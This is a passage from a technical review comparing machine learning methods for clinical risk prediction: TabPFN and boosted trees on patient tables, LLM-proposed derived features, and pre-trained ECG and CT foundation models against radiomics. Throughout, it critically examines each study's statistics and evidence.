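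That weighting makes the predicted risks less accurate. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1, so lower is better. The small network scored 0.18 in Malaysia and 0.22 in India. Giving every patient the Chinese average of 27.6% would have scored about 0.17 and 0.22, so although the network could rank patients, its predicted risks were no more accurate than a constant.

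Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o scored 0.73 in Malaysia and 0.57 in India at its single cut-off. GPT-4o is old by 2026 standards, so these figures are weak evidence of what current language models could do.

The comparison gives limited support to engineered features. The FIB-4 formula, which needed no labels from these patients, did about as well in Malaysia as models trained on 486 biopsies, and probably somewhat worse in India. With that many patients, a learned model may not need the formula. When Angelakis and colleagues removed FIB-4 from TabPFN's inputs but kept the variables used to calculate it, performance in cross-validation on the Chinese patients did not drop.

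### Regression, trees and networks before TabPFN

For years the main question about clinical tables was whether machine learning improved on logistic regression. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression for clinical prediction models* (Christodoulou et al., 2019) covers 71 studies. The median study had 1,250 patients and eight outcome events per candidate predictor.

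Christodoulou and colleagues found 282 comparisons of machine learning with regression and judged 145 of them to have a low risk of bias. In those 145, the average difference in AUC was zero. For a regression AUC of 0.75, the 95% interval for machine learning's average AUC ran from 0.71 to 0.78. In the 137 comparisons with a high risk of bias, machine learning had the higher average, equivalent to an AUC of 0.81 when regression had 0.75. Its apparent advantage came from the weaker studies, which fits the concerns about leakage and uneven tuning in the radiomics comparisons.

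"Machine learning" in that review mostly meant decision trees, random forests, small neural networks and support vector machines. In 2022, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux compared tree-based models with newer deep networks in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* They used 45 datasets from many fields and capped the training sets at 10,000 rows. The tree-based models performed better, even after extensive tuning of the networks, and the team ran experiments to find out why.

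One reason Grinsztajn and colleagues proposed for the trees' advantage is that networks favour smooth functions. A tree splits patients at a value, such as a platelet count of 150, and can give very different predictions on either side. Clinical data can contain such jumps because doctors often act at fixed thresholds. When the researchers smoothed the outcomes in the training data, the trees lost much of their accuracy, while the networks lost little.

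Uninformative columns also hurt networks more than trees. A tree can ignore a column by never splitting on it, but a standard network starts out using every column and has to learn which to ignore. The gap between them narrowed when the researchers removed uninformative columns and widened when they added more.

The last reason trees do better than networks is that columns such as age and sodium are separate quantities, and a tree considers them one at a time. A plain network learns equally well from mixtures such as 0.6 × age + 0.8 × sodium, so it gains nothing from receiving the columns in their natural form. When Grinsztajn and colleagues replaced the columns with random mixtures of this kind, the networks beat the trees.

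These are differences in inductive bias. Trees suit tables for much the same reason that convolution suits images. The tests excluded very small datasets, so they do not show which method is best for a dataset of 200 patients. They also predate the pre-trained networks that now lead many benchmarks.

### How TabPFN works

TabPFN gets its inductive bias from pre-training. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the technical report of the company that develops it, the current version learned only from synthetic tables. The training procedure has four steps:

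1. A program invents a table. It draws a random system of causes and effects, calculates some columns from others, and picks one column as the label.
2. The program hides the labels of some rows.
3. The network reads the whole table, including the remaining labels, and predicts the hidden ones.
4. The training program compares the predictions with the true labels, adjusts the weights slightly, and moves on to a new table.

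After training on millions of tables, the network has learned a general procedure for predicting a missing label from labelled examples. To use it, a hospital supplies the records of its labelled patients and its new patients together. The network predicts the new patients' labels in a single pass, without changing its weights. This is called in-context learning, because the labelled records serve as context for the prediction.

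TabPFN-3 is a transformer, the same general type of network as a language model. It first summarises how the values in each column are distributed. It then condenses each patient's row into one list of numbers and compares the new patient's list with those of the labelled patients. The comparison gives every labelled patient a weight, and the predicted risk is the weighted average of their labels. If three labelled patients get weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first and third have the disease, the predicted risk is 0.7. In practice, the model averages over several such comparisons and over differently prepared copies of the table.

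The procedure approximates Bayesian inference, which averages the predictions of possible rules, giving more weight to rules that fit the data better. Suppose only two rules could have produced a table, and rule A gives a new patient a risk of 80% while rule B gives 20%. If the rules were equally plausible beforehand and the known labels are nine times as likely under rule A, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the predicted risk is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The synthetic tables determine which rules the network treats as plausible beforehand.

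Standard TabPFN uses no medical knowledge. It encodes how columns in a table tend to relate to one another, but not that AST is a liver enzyme. FIB-4, by contrast, encodes a relation that holds for livers and is useless for any other table. Both reduce the number of labels needed by narrowing the range of likely patterns.

TabPFN's maximum table size has grown quickly. Prior Labs lists 1,000 rows for the first version, 10,000 for the second and 100,000 for version 2.5. TabPFN-3 handles a million rows with up to 200 columns, or 1,000 rows with up to 20,000 columns, a shape that would fit most radiomics datasets.

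### TabPFN-3 against boosted trees

*Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (Cannistraci and Vogt, October 2026) reports results for eight public clinical datasets. The models tested include TabPFN-3 and XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees. The scores are AUCs averaged over three random splits and, for the two datasets with three possible diagnoses, also over the diagnoses.

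| Dataset | Rows in training split | Rows TabPFN-3 used | TabPFN-3 | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 184 | 184 | 0.901 | 0.885 |
| Breast cancer | 475 | 475 | 0.995 | 0.988 |
| Diabetes | 522 | 522 | 0.842 | 0.828 |
| Fetal heart monitoring | 1,446 | 1,446 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| Thyroid disease | 2,565 | 2,565 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| SUPPORT2, seriously ill patients | 6,191 | 3,000 | 0.979 | 0.981 |
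| MIMIC-III, intensive care | about 18,000 | 3,000 | 0.792 | 0.819 |
| eICU, intensive care | about 20,400 | 3,000 | 0.759 | 0.792 |

TabPFN-3 beats XGBoost on the four smallest datasets and trails it on the four largest. This does not establish a crossover with dataset size, because the two models were given different data. Cannistraci and Vogt gave TabPFN-3 at most 3,000 labelled rows and describe no such cap for XGBoost, which apparently trained on six times as many on MIMIC-III. They also chose XGBoost's settings using the labels of a further 12% of patients, whose data they did not give to TabPFN-3.

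Cannistraci and Vogt chose the cap for their experiment, and it is well below what TabPFN-3 can handle. They wanted to know how much of each network they could remove, which only required the full and reduced networks to see the same rows. Their results therefore cannot show whether TabPFN-3 would still trail on intensive-care data if it had all 18,000 rows. TabFM, a much larger pre-trained network for tables, reached 0.811 on MIMIC-III under the same cap, only 0.008 behind XGBoost.

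The small datasets give a fairer comparison, but the differences on them are slight. On the diabetes data, TabPFN-3 led by 0.014, but the standard deviation of scores between splits was 0.028 for TabPFN-3 and 0.022 for XGBoost. The heart disease test set had only 54 patients. TabPFN-3 was ahead on all three of the smallest datasets, which is mild evidence of a real advantage of about 0.01.

Cannistraci and Vogt replaced 23 of TabPFN-3's 24 main layers with one linear formula, fitted without any labels. The model's AUC fell by 0.009 on MIMIC-III and 0.002 on the diabetes data. Most of its accuracy seems to come from the initial stages that summarise columns and rows. TabPFN's advantage in classifying patients from a table apparently comes more from what it learned in pre-training than from its depth.

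### The 17% claim

*Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN 2.5 with twelve other models on twelve yes-or-no clinical tasks. TabPFN beat the best traditional model in two of them, which is the source of the 17% figure that circulated in 2026. Most of the differences in AUC, in either direction, were within 0.02.

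The percentage understates TabPFN's performance because Shaktah and colleagues compared it with whichever of the twelve other models had the highest AUC on each task, chosen after seeing the results. If all thirteen models were equally good and chance decided the order, TabPFN would come first in about 8% of tasks (one in 13). Two wins out of twelve is slightly better than that. A hospital also has to choose its model before it knows which one will win. LightGBM, another boosted-tree program, was the most frequent winner among the twelve, but it came first in only six tasks.

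The confidence intervals also make the result look more certain than it is. The intervals for TabPFN and the best other model did not overlap in any of the twelve tasks. But Shaktah and colleagues resampled only the training patients and kept one fixed test set for each task, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty from the choice of test patients.

The study's main limitation for small studies is that its cohorts ranged from 788 to 139,528 patients, and hardly any were of the size where TabPFN should help most. Its results are a good reason not to replace a well-tuned boosted-tree model on a large cancer registry. TabPFN also took 5.5 times as long to run as the best other model, even with a powerful graphics processor, although Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3 is up to 20 times faster than version 2.5.

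Shaktah and colleagues also counted earlier clinical studies that compared TabPFN with other methods. Their figures add up to seven studies that favoured TabPFN, seven that favoured traditional models and seven with mixed results.

### Results on small hospital datasets

*Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction* (2026) better represents cohorts of a few hundred patients. Wu, Qi and colleagues compared ten models on eight datasets from a hospital in Jining, China. The table shows the AUCs of TabPFN and CatBoost, the strongest boosted-tree model in the study.

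| Task | Patients | TabPFN | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke of unknown cause, from laboratory tests | 289 | 0.887 | 0.883 |
| Stroke of unknown cause, from heart ultrasound | 310 | 0.784 | 0.786 |
| Fungal infection with influenza | 340 | 0.911 | 0.918 |
| Kidney injury in intensive care | 741 | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Blood clots in intensive care | 789 | 0.777 | 0.775 |
| Adenomyosis, a disease of the womb | 1,192 | 0.901 | 0.887 |
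| Second fracture, from bone metabolism | 1,730 | 0.842 | 0.831 |
| Second fracture, from metabolic measures | 1,741 | 0.846 | 0.810 |

(One passage in the study gives CatBoost's score for kidney injury as 0.889, which is probably a misprint.)

TabPFN had the highest AUC of the ten models on five of the eight datasets. It was level with CatBoost on datasets with fewer than 800 patients, and its clear leads were all on datasets with more than 1,000. If pre-training mattered most in the smallest cohorts, one would expect the reverse, but eight datasets from one hospital are too few to establish a pattern. The p-values also make several of the differences look larger than they are, because Wu and colleagues reshuffled the same patients into training and test folds ten times, which makes the average more stable but adds no new patients.

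Logistic regression performed about as well as TabPFN on some tasks but much worse on others. It reached 0.785 on the ultrasound data, within 0.001 of TabPFN, but only 0.693 for blood clots, where TabPFN reached 0.777. The gap for blood clots is plausibly due to thresholds or interactions in the data that a plain regression cannot represent without derived columns.

The study's other deep networks were not pre-trained on other tables, and most did badly. TabNet had an AUC of 0.350 on the first stroke dataset. Too little data should push a model's AUC towards 0.5, so a score this far below that suggests something was wrong with the setup. Wu and colleagues tuned the regression and tree models but initially ran these networks on default or recommended settings, because tuning them on two small datasets took about 24 hours of computing. The results show what a clinical team with little computing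 power could expect, but they probably understate what the networks can do.

Only some deep networks need many labels to perform well on tables. With 300 labelled patients, TabPFN, a deep network, matches the best tree models, partly because someone has already summarised each patient's data in meaningful columns.

### Larger tables and unfamiliar groups

*Beyond IID* (2026) covers a much wider range of data, comparing eleven models on 142 datasets from many fields. Pre-trained networks for tables led on small datasets and remained competitive up to 100,000 rows. Boosted trees and conventional networks did better on larger datasets and on grouped data, where the test rows come from groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN, contributed to the study, so the unfavourable findings are unlikely to reflect a bias against TabPFN.

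The weak results of pre-trained networks on large datasets come mainly from TabICLv2. The researchers ran TabPFN 2.6 only on datasets with up to 100,000 training rows, and for larger ones they substituted the score of a random forest with default settings. Prior Labs reports that on datasets with up to a million rows, TabPFN-3 beats boosted trees tuned for eight hours, but the comparison did not include this model.

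The result for grouped data matters more for small clinical studies. Many patient tables have several rows per person, one for each visit or scan. A random split puts the same person in both the training and test sets, and a model can score well by recognising individuals. TabPFN bases its prediction on labelled rows that resemble the new one, so such a split could inflate its score in particular.

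### Derived columns from a language model

The FIB-4 formula took specialists, biopsies and years of use to establish. A language model trained on much of the same medical literature can propose hundreds of such formulas in an hour. *MedFeat* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this for tables of patient data.

MedFeat first trains an ordinary model on the raw columns and measures how much each column contributes to its predictions. It then picks several small groups of columns, favouring the influential ones, and prompts a language model to suggest a new column for each group. The prompt describes what the prediction model cannot do alone. For logistic regression, it requests products, ratios and curves, and discourages simple rescaling, which a regression can already do by changing a weight. FIB-4 is the kind of column it would request. MedFeat tests each suggestion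 on validation patients, keeps the best group if it passes, and starts again.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on seven tasks from American and British hospital records and a long-running survey of older Americans. They also tested OpenFE, an automatic method that combines columns using generic operations, without medical knowledge. The table shows AUCs averaged over five random splits.

| Task | Regression: raw | + OpenFE | + MedFeat | XGBoost: raw | + OpenFE | + MedFeat |
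|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.756 | 0.577 | 0.786 | 0.756 | 0.738 | 0.779 |
| Death within ten years | 0.750 | 0.626 | 0.755 | 0.683 | 0.692 | 0.702 |
| Heart failure | 0.663 | 0.556 | 0.679 | 0.674 | 0.656 | 0.688 |
| Death on a ward | 0.839 | 0.491 | 0.842 | 0.710 | 0.748 | 0.758 |
| Cognitive impairment | 0.756 | 0.709 | 0.770 | 0.738 | 0.747 | 0.754 |
| Discharge | 0.695 | 0.654 | 0.714 | 0.710 | 0.689 | 0.713 |
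| Readmission | 0.576 | 0.563 | 0.598 | 0.587 | 0.590 | 0.594 |

MedFeat's columns improved the AUC on every task, by an average of 0.016 for regression and 0.019 for XGBoost. The average gain of more than 10% given in the study's summary is a relative change in F1, which was often very low before the columns were added. For deaths in intensive care, regression's F1 rose from 0.083 to 0.109, a relative gain of 31%.

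Adding columns can also make predictions much worse. OpenFE's columns gave worse results than the raw table on all seven tasks with regression and on three with XGBoost. Regression has to estimate a weight for every added column, while trees can leave out useless ones. For ward deaths, the regression result fell from 0.839 to 0.491. Overfitting may not fully explain such a large drop, and some of the new columns may have had extreme values that distorted the regression.

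Much of MedFeat's improvement probably came from telling the language model which columns matter and what the prediction model lacks. This guidance is its main difference from CAAFE, an earlier method that also gives a language model a description of the dataset and asks for useful columns. With regression, CAAFE raised the AUC by only about 0.002 on average, so medical knowledge alone did not account for MedFeat's gains.

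The choice of model sometimes mattered more than the choice of columns. In predicting ward deaths, regression on the raw columns scored 0.839, while XGBoost scored only 0.758 even with MedFeat's features.

MedFeat also depends on labels in a way that FIB-4 does not, because every round uses the validation patients' outcomes to decide which columns to keep. A large hospital database has enough patients for this. In a study with 20 validation patients, the best of several suggestions would often win by luck, as happens when researchers search through radiomics features.

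### Feature code written without labels

*When LLMs Analyze Scars* avoids this problem by having the language model write the features before it receives any patient data. The task is to tell keloids, which grow beyond the original wound, from hypertrophic scars, which stay within it. The researchers ask the language model for a short program that measures a photograph according to two scales doctors use to assess scars. The program runs on the hospital's computers, so no photograph leaves the hospital. It always produces the same numbers for the same image.

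One feature compares the scar's redness with that of healthy skin nearby. If the scar averages 22 on a scale from green to red, and the surrounding skin averages 14 with a standard deviation of 4, the feature is (22 − 14) / 4 = 2. Measuring against the patient's own skin cancels out some of the variation in skin tone and lighting. Another feature, solidity, divides the scar's area by the area inside a string pulled tight around it. A compact scar scores close to 1, and one with irregular extensions scores lower.

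It is hard to say how much of this knowledge came from the language model, because a plastic surgeon helped write the instructions, which name the scales and the groups of features to include. Performance dropped without that context, which suggests that part of the benefit came from the surgeon. The study's error bars are also much wider than the gains MedFeat achieved, so an effect of the size that Zhang and colleagues measured on hospital records would not be detectable in the scar data.

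## Benchmarks of pre-trained models on scans, heart tracings and brain recordings

TabPFN is pre-trained on artificial tables. For scans, heart tracings and brain recordings, researchers can pre-train a network on real data, because hospitals store millions of recordings that nobody has labelled for research. Benchmarks of these networks mostly measure how many labels pre-training saves, and fewer compare the resulting features with engineered ones.

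### Learning from unlabelled recordings

Self-supervised learning creates a training task from the data itself, so nobody has to supply a diagnosis. One common method hides part of a heart tracing and trains a network to fill it in. The network must learn regularities such as the normal shape of a heartbeat to do this well.

Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise which items belong together. *CardioLoom* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) used this method on 2.8 million ECGs and cardiologists' reports on them. In a simplified version with four tracings and four reports, the network scores how similar each tracing is to each report. If a tracing scores 2 with its own report and 0 with the other three, the correct match gets a probability of e² / (e² + 3), or 0.71. Training then adjusts the network's weights to raise that probability.

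Pre-training with reports reuses diagnoses that doctors recorded in their ordinary work, but it also limits what the network learns. Lewis, Chiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *MS-ECG-FM* that matching tracings only to ECG reports gives the network no reward for encoding signs that those reports leave out. They therefore also used discharge summaries and reports on heart ultrasounds and chest X-rays.

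The difference was clear on EchoNext, a public dataset of ECGs from patients who had also had a heart ultrasound. With a simple classification head trained on all the labels, their network had an AUC of 0.834. Four other pre-trained networks scored between 0.766 and 0.792, and a network with random weights scored 0.761.

A respectable AUC is not enough to show that pre-training helped. Across 98 diagnoses, the random network had an average AUC of 0.836, compared with 0.936 for the best pre-trained one. Random filters preserve much of the information in a tracing, and a classification head can extract some of it.

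### Frozen embeddings and fine-tuning

A pre-trained network converts a recording into an embedding, a list of numbers taken from one of its last layers. The simplest approach is to freeze the network's weights, compute one embedding per patient, and train a small classification head on the embeddings. Pleasure and colleagues did this with their prostate slides. Statistically, a frozen embedding resembles a set of radiomics features, since both are fixed lists of numbers and the task's labels are needed only to train the head.

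Fine-tuning also adjusts the network's own weights, starting from their pre-trained values. This can lower the approximation error because the features adapt to the task, but it requires estimating more weights from the same labels. Do, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adapted Fine-Tuning of ECG Foundation Models*, measured the effect on EchoNext with about 72,000 training recordings. Their network, ECG-FM, condenses the signal in a first stage and then passes it through 12 blocks of layers.

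| Part trained on the labels | Weights trained | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Classification head only | 0.6 million | 0.823 |
| Head and last block | 13 million | 0.840 |
| Head and last 5 blocks | 41 million | 0.850 |
| Head and last 9 blocks | 70 million | 0.851 |
| Everything | 91 million | 0.848 |

Fine-tuning less than half of the network produced most of the gain. With 200 labelled patients instead of 72,000 recordings, even that much might worsen performance.

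Fine-tuning is also easy to get wrong. *Benchmarking ECG FMs* used a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower for the pre-trained layers than for the head. With a single rate throughout, the AUC of the HuBERT-ECG network fell from 0.915 to 0.499 on one dataset, which is no better than guessing. A team that used a single rate could easily and wrongly conclude that pre-training was worthless.

Pre-training weakens the first premise of the case for engineered features, which is that deep networks need many labels. Pre-trained networks still need a lot of data, but most of it can be unlabelled or labelled for another purpose, and one round of pre-training can serve many tasks. Pre-training therefore lowers the network's D in the crossover formula.

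Pre-training does not always make D small. The scan networks described below produce at least 768 numbers per patient, several times as many as a basic radiomics list contains. A head trained on these embeddings from 200 patients can overfit, just as a radiomics model can. Frozen embeddings might beat engineered features on a small cohort, but pre-training alone does not establish that they do.

### Scan features borrowed from photographs

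Early tests gave little sign that pre-trained models outperform radiomics. *Predictive performance of radiomic models* (Demircioğlu, 2022) compared radiomics with features from four networks trained on everyday photographs, using ten public datasets of 53 to 244 patients each. The difference was not statistically significant on any dataset.

The network features had the higher AUC on eight of the ten datasets, but two equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time. The comparison also favoured the networks, because Demircioğlu reported the best result from 72 sets of network features and the best from only eight sets of radiomics features. The largest gaps, 0.08 to 0.10, were on datasets with 157, 97 and 53 patients, where the best of many results is most likely to be high by chance.

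The larger benchmark from 2023, which also found no significant difference, included networks pre-trained on medical scans. Their AUC was more than 0.05 lower than that of radiomics, so medical pre-training did not guarantee useful features at the time. Demircioğlu also found that adding every hand-crafted feature to the deep ones raised the AUC by an average of 0.054. But the best fused model scored 0.798 against 0.789 for hand-crafted features alone (p = 0.92), so most of the gain was in networks that had been weak before the features were added.

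Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because most of their networks processed one slice at a time and were pre-trained on photographs, while newer networks have been pre-trained on far larger collections of scans.

### Lung scans: the set-up

In July 2026, Neukirch, Maurer and Strodthoff published *Foundation Models vs. Radiomics for Lung Computed Tomography*, a comparison aimed at small cohorts. They trained models on CT scans from 338 patients with lung cancer and tested them on scans from 84 others in the same collection and 211 in a separate one. They varied three main parts of the pipeline.

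The first was the source of the features. Curia and its successor Curia-2 are networks pre-trained without labels on medical scans, 150,000 examinations in Curia's case. DINOv3 was pre-trained on ordinary images. The other two sources were sets of 105 standard radiomics features, one computed slice by slice and the other on the whole tumour.

Neukirch and colleagues then tried seven classification heads: TabPFN and the similar TabICL, two kinds of boosted trees (XGBoost and CatBoost), a random forest, logistic regression, and ridge regression, which they used only to estimate age.

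The pre-trained networks received an outline of the tumour, an outline of the lungs, or no outline, while radiomics always used the tumour outline. Combining these options with different ways of averaging over patches and slices gives roughly 300 pipelines per task.

Curia divides each slice into 1,024 small square patches and produces an embedding of 768 numbers for each patch, so a scan with 100 slices yields over 100,000 embeddings. The pipeline keeps the embeddings of patches inside the chosen outline and condenses them into a single list of numbers. An outline can therefore help a pre-trained network, and not only radiomics, by removing patches that show the spine or the heart.

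The main measure was a worst-case score, the lower of a pipeline's AUCs in the two test cohorts. This penalises pipelines that work in only one cohort, but it understates performance when test sets are small. Only 63 patients in the second collection had a usable survival label. By the Hanley–McNeil formula, a survival model with a true AUC of 0.60 in both cohorts would have an average worst-case score of about 0.56.

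### Lung scans: the results

Radiomics had the highest median score for distinguishing early from advanced tumour stages and for predicting two-year survival. Curia had the highest median for histology, which meant distinguishing squamous cell cancers from other types. The best single pipeline for stage used radiomics and TabICL and scored 0.722, while the best for histology used Curia and scored 0.632.

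Comparing medians is somewhat unfair to the pre-trained networks because every radiomics pipeline had the tumour outline, whereas the medians for Curia, Curia-2 and DINOv3 include pipelines with a lung outline or none. The tumour outline made a large difference for stage, so part of the radiomics lead there probably comes from the outline rather than the features. Neukirch and colleagues note that the Curia models came close to the best stage score when they also had the tumour outline.

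Most of the scores are low. The table shows four of the pipelines that did best across the three clinical tasks.

| Features, outline and head | Stage | Survival | Histology | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curia, tumour, CatBoost | 0.668 | 0.543 | 0.582 | 0.598 |
| Whole-tumour radiomics, TabPFN | 0.686 | 0.587 | 0.538 | 0.604 |
| Slice-by-slice radiomics, random forest | 0.622 | 0.546 | 0.580 | 0.583 |
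| Curia-2, lungs, logistic regression | 0.535 | 0.616 | 0.576 | 0.576 |

Neukirch and colleagues recommend the first pipeline as a safe default because it had the best average rank. Whole-tumour radiomics with TabPFN has the highest average AUC of the 15 pipelines they list, 0.006 above the first pipeline. That difference means very little, but the recommendation does depend on whether one averages ranks or AUCs. Neither pipeline predicts survival well enough to be of much use to a doctor.

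The recommendation is also based on the test results, since no third cohort was available to check it. Choosing the best of 300 pipelines this way tends to favour those that scored well by chance. This upward bias counteracts the downward bias of the worst-case score.

The fourth pipeline needs no tumour outline, and software can outline lungs automatically. The pipeline did as well as the others at predicting survival and histology, but was close to chance at predicting stage. It could still be a reasonable choice for some tasks at a hospital without staff to outline tumours.

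### Which choice mattered on the lung scans

Neukirch and colleagues also measured the gap between the best and worst options for each design choice, holding everything else fixed. The classification head produced the largest gap for survival and histology, and they concluded that it mattered most for those tasks.

However, the spread between best and worst grows with the number of options, even if all the options are equally good. The last column of this table shows the spread expected for survival if scores varied only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.05, a value chosen here to fit the data.

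| Design choice | Options | Observed spread | Spread from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging within a slice | 2 | 0.060 | 0.056 |
| Averaging across slices | 3 | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| Outline | 3 | 0.089 | 0.085 |
| Classification head | 6 | 0.129 | 0.127 |

The match is very close, and histology shows the same pattern with a standard deviation of about 0.04. The spreads are not evidence that the head matters, though it may. For survival, the source of the features had a spread of 0.110. Chance would produce a spread of 0.085 with three options and 0.116 with five, and the number of options depended on the outline. So there is little sign that choosing between engineered and learned features made any difference for survival.

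For stage, however, the outline's spread was 0.176, more than twice what chance would produce. Stage depends heavily on the size of the tumour, which an outline shows directly. This result resembles that of the schwannoma study, in which an outline of the tumour helped far more than switching from learned to engineered features.

Pre-trained networks may have an advantage in predicting histology because some of the evidence lies outside the tumour. Squamous cancers tend to grow near the centre of the chest and often block an airway, which makes part of the lung collapse. Radiomics features from inside the tumour outline cannot capture this collapse. Consistent with this, the lung outline gave a slightly higher median for histology than the tumour outline.

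Several Curia-2 pipelines scored higher for histology in the second collection than in the first. Neukirch and colleagues suggest this may be partly because 83% of the tumours there were non-squamous, which makes the majority class easier to predict. That explanation is doubtful because AUC does not depend on the proportions of the two classes. Chance is a simpler explanation, since the second collection had only about 35 squamous tumours.

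The pre-trained networks were also better at estimating age, as in the heart-tracing study by Zvuloni and colleagues. The lowest worst-case error was 5.4 years, compared with about 8 years from always guessing the average age. Signs of ageing appear throughout the lungs, and no radiomics feature of a tumour was designed to measure them.

### A label calculated from the features' own input

Another task in the lung benchmark was partly circular. The models had to predict whether a tumour's volume was above or below 39,039 mm³, the median in the first collection (equivalent to a sphere about 42 mm across). Neukirch and colleagues calculated the true answer from the tumour outline.

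Radiomics starts from the same outline, and its shape features include volume, so a model only has to find that feature and learn the cut-off. In real use, the outline would already give the answer, so nobody would need a prediction. Radiomics did very well on this task, and choosing an outline mattered more than anything else, with a spread of 0.42. Neukirch and colleagues point out the circularity and exclude the task from their overall ranking.

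Similar problems can be harder to spot. A study might label a tumour as growing if its outlined volume increases between two scans, then predict growth with features computed from both outlines. Such a model could predict the label well without adding any information to the measurement that produced it.

### Head and neck cancer: a lead that depended on the head

Schmitz, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Performance of Foundation Model Derived Embeddings with Traditional Approaches*, used planning CT scans from a larger cohort to predict whether head and neck cancer would spread to distant organs within two years. The training set had 1,819 patients, including 291 whose cancer spread within that time, and the test set had 508.

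The pre-trained model was CT Foundation, which learned from more than 500,000 CT scans and their radiology reports. It turns a scan into 1,408 numbers without needing an outline of the tumour, whereas all 1,316 radiomics features required one. The team also trained a vision transformer from scratch on the region around the tumour. All the image models also received 14 clinical variables, such as age, smoking and tumour stage.

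| Features | AUC, neural network head | AUC, support vector machine head |
|---|---|---|
| CT Foundation | 0.791 | 0.791 |
| Radiomics | 0.772 | 0.792 |
| Transformer trained from scratch | 0.753 | – |
| Radiomics and transformer | 0.794 | – |
| Clinical variables only | – | 0.771 |

The results are best read as a tie between CT Foundation and radiomics. According to the study's summary, CT Foundation outperformed radiomics, 0.791 against 0.772, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.285 after correction for multiple comparisons) and disappeared when the team used a support vector machine as the head. Without the clinical variables, radiomics was slightly ahead, at 0.718 against 0.707.

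The scans may have added little to the clinical variables, which alone scored 0.771 (95% interval 0.711 to 0.832). That interval includes every other score in the table. When two sets of features both add little beyond a patient's age and stage, models that combine each set with the clinical variables will score similarly, whichever set is better.

Schmitz and colleagues trained about 97 million weights in the transformer, compared with some 2,600 in the head on CT Foundation's embeddings. Even with more than 1,800 patients, the transformer had the lowest AUC of any model, although its confidence interval overlaps with the others. This fits the old view that end-to-end training needs many labels. That view has little bearing on frozen embeddings, because they leave far fewer weights to train.

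Even when its performance is only tied, CT Foundation has a practical advantage because it doesn't need a hand-drawn tumour outline. Schmitz and colleagues did use the tumour's position to trim the scans before uploading them, but only to save space. In a cohort treated with radiotherapy, the outlines already exist because doctors need them to plan the treatment. In other cohorts, avoiding them could save far more expert time than any reduction in the number of diagnostic labels. However, CT Foundation runs on an outside cloud service, so a hospital has to upload its scans.

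### How many ECG labels pre-training saves

*Benchmarking ECG FMs* covers eight pre-trained networks and 26 tasks. The ninefold saving in labels mentioned earlier comes from one of its experiments, on EchoNext. The researchers trained the models on smaller and smaller subsets of the recordings and fitted a curve to each model's errors. They used the curves to calculate how many labels a fine-tuned, pre-trained network needs to match S4, a good network trained from scratch.

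| Labels used by S4 | ECGFounder | ECG-JEPA | ECG-CPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 30% | 11% | 21% |
| 500 | 40% | 17% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 27% | 34% |
| 2,000 | 62% | 40% | 40% |

The pre-trained networks need 11% to 51% as many labelled recordings to match S4 when it is trained on 250 to 1,000. At the low end, 11% of 250 is about 27 recordings. The study's main text gives the upper end as 62%, but its detailed results show that 62% is the figure for 2,000 recordings.

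The figure of 27 recordings is extrapolated, because the smallest subset used for training was 1/128 of the training set. If that set was the standard one of about 72,000 recordings, which Do and colleagues used, the smallest subset had around 570. The pre-trained figures in the first three rows range from 27 to 510 recordings, so they would all be extrapolated. The 2,000 row has better support, and the saving there is roughly 40% to 60%.

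A large saving in labels can also correspond to only a small gain in AUC. According to the fitted curves, S4 has an AUC of about 0.75 with 1,000 labels and ECG-JEPA about 0.77. Both curves are nearly flat, so ECG-JEPA would need only 27% as many labels to match S4.

Only three of the eight pre-trained networks consistently beat S4 at reading adult ECGs, and none was significantly better at predicting events such as death or admission to intensive care. ECG-CPC was the most successful overall, although it had only 3.8 million weights and four of the others had around 90 million or more. ECGFounder and ECG-JEPA also matched S4 at reading adult ECGs with their weights frozen, which is more practical for a small team.

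Since S4 is a deep network, these ratios measure how much pre-training reduces the number of labels needed compared with training from scratch. They do not show whether 27% of the labels would be enough for a pre-trained model to beat a random forest with good engineered features.

### Pre-training on reports and rare heart diseases

CardioLoom gave a larger saving in a different kind of test. Yu and colleagues had 505,171 labelled training ECGs and compared their pre-trained network with one of the same design without pre-training. They scored both networks by AUPRC, averaged over 45 routine diagnoses.

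| Share of training patients used | Pre-trained | Not pre-trained | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.420 | 0.206 | 0.214 |
| 10% | 0.559 | 0.366 | 0.193 |
| 100% | 0.624 | 0.549 | 0.075 |

With a tenth of the patients, the pre-trained network slightly outperformed the other network trained on all of them. But even 1% of these patients supplied about 5,000 recordings, far more than most clinical cohorts contain. The pre-trained network had also learned from millions of reports that included many of the same diagnoses. A hospital that reuses the network has fewer recordings to label, although much of the annotation was done earlier and elsewhere.

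Pre-training was less helpful for rare diseases, where labels are scarcest. Yu and colleagues tested five, including cardiac amyloidosis, in which abnormal protein builds up in the heart muscle. CardioLoom's average AUPRC was 0.020, against 0.008 without pre-training and about 0.02 for two other pre-trained networks. For amyloidosis, it found 57 of 115 affected recordings but raised 1,220 false alarms. The 115 recordings came from only 11 patients, so these figures are very uncertain.

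### A comparison with 166 engineered ECG features

The EchoNext study by Do and colleagues did include engineered features. A standard program computed 166 numbers from each heart tracing, describing the timing of the heartbeats, the shape of the waves, the frequencies in the signal and the relations between leads. XGBoost used them to predict six conditions, including weak pumping and leaking valves, which ultrasound had confirmed or ruled out.

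| Model | AUC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| 166 features, XGBoost | 0.802 | 0.329 |
| Network trained from scratch | 0.825 | 0.383 |
| Pre-trained network, frozen | 0.823 | 0.367 |
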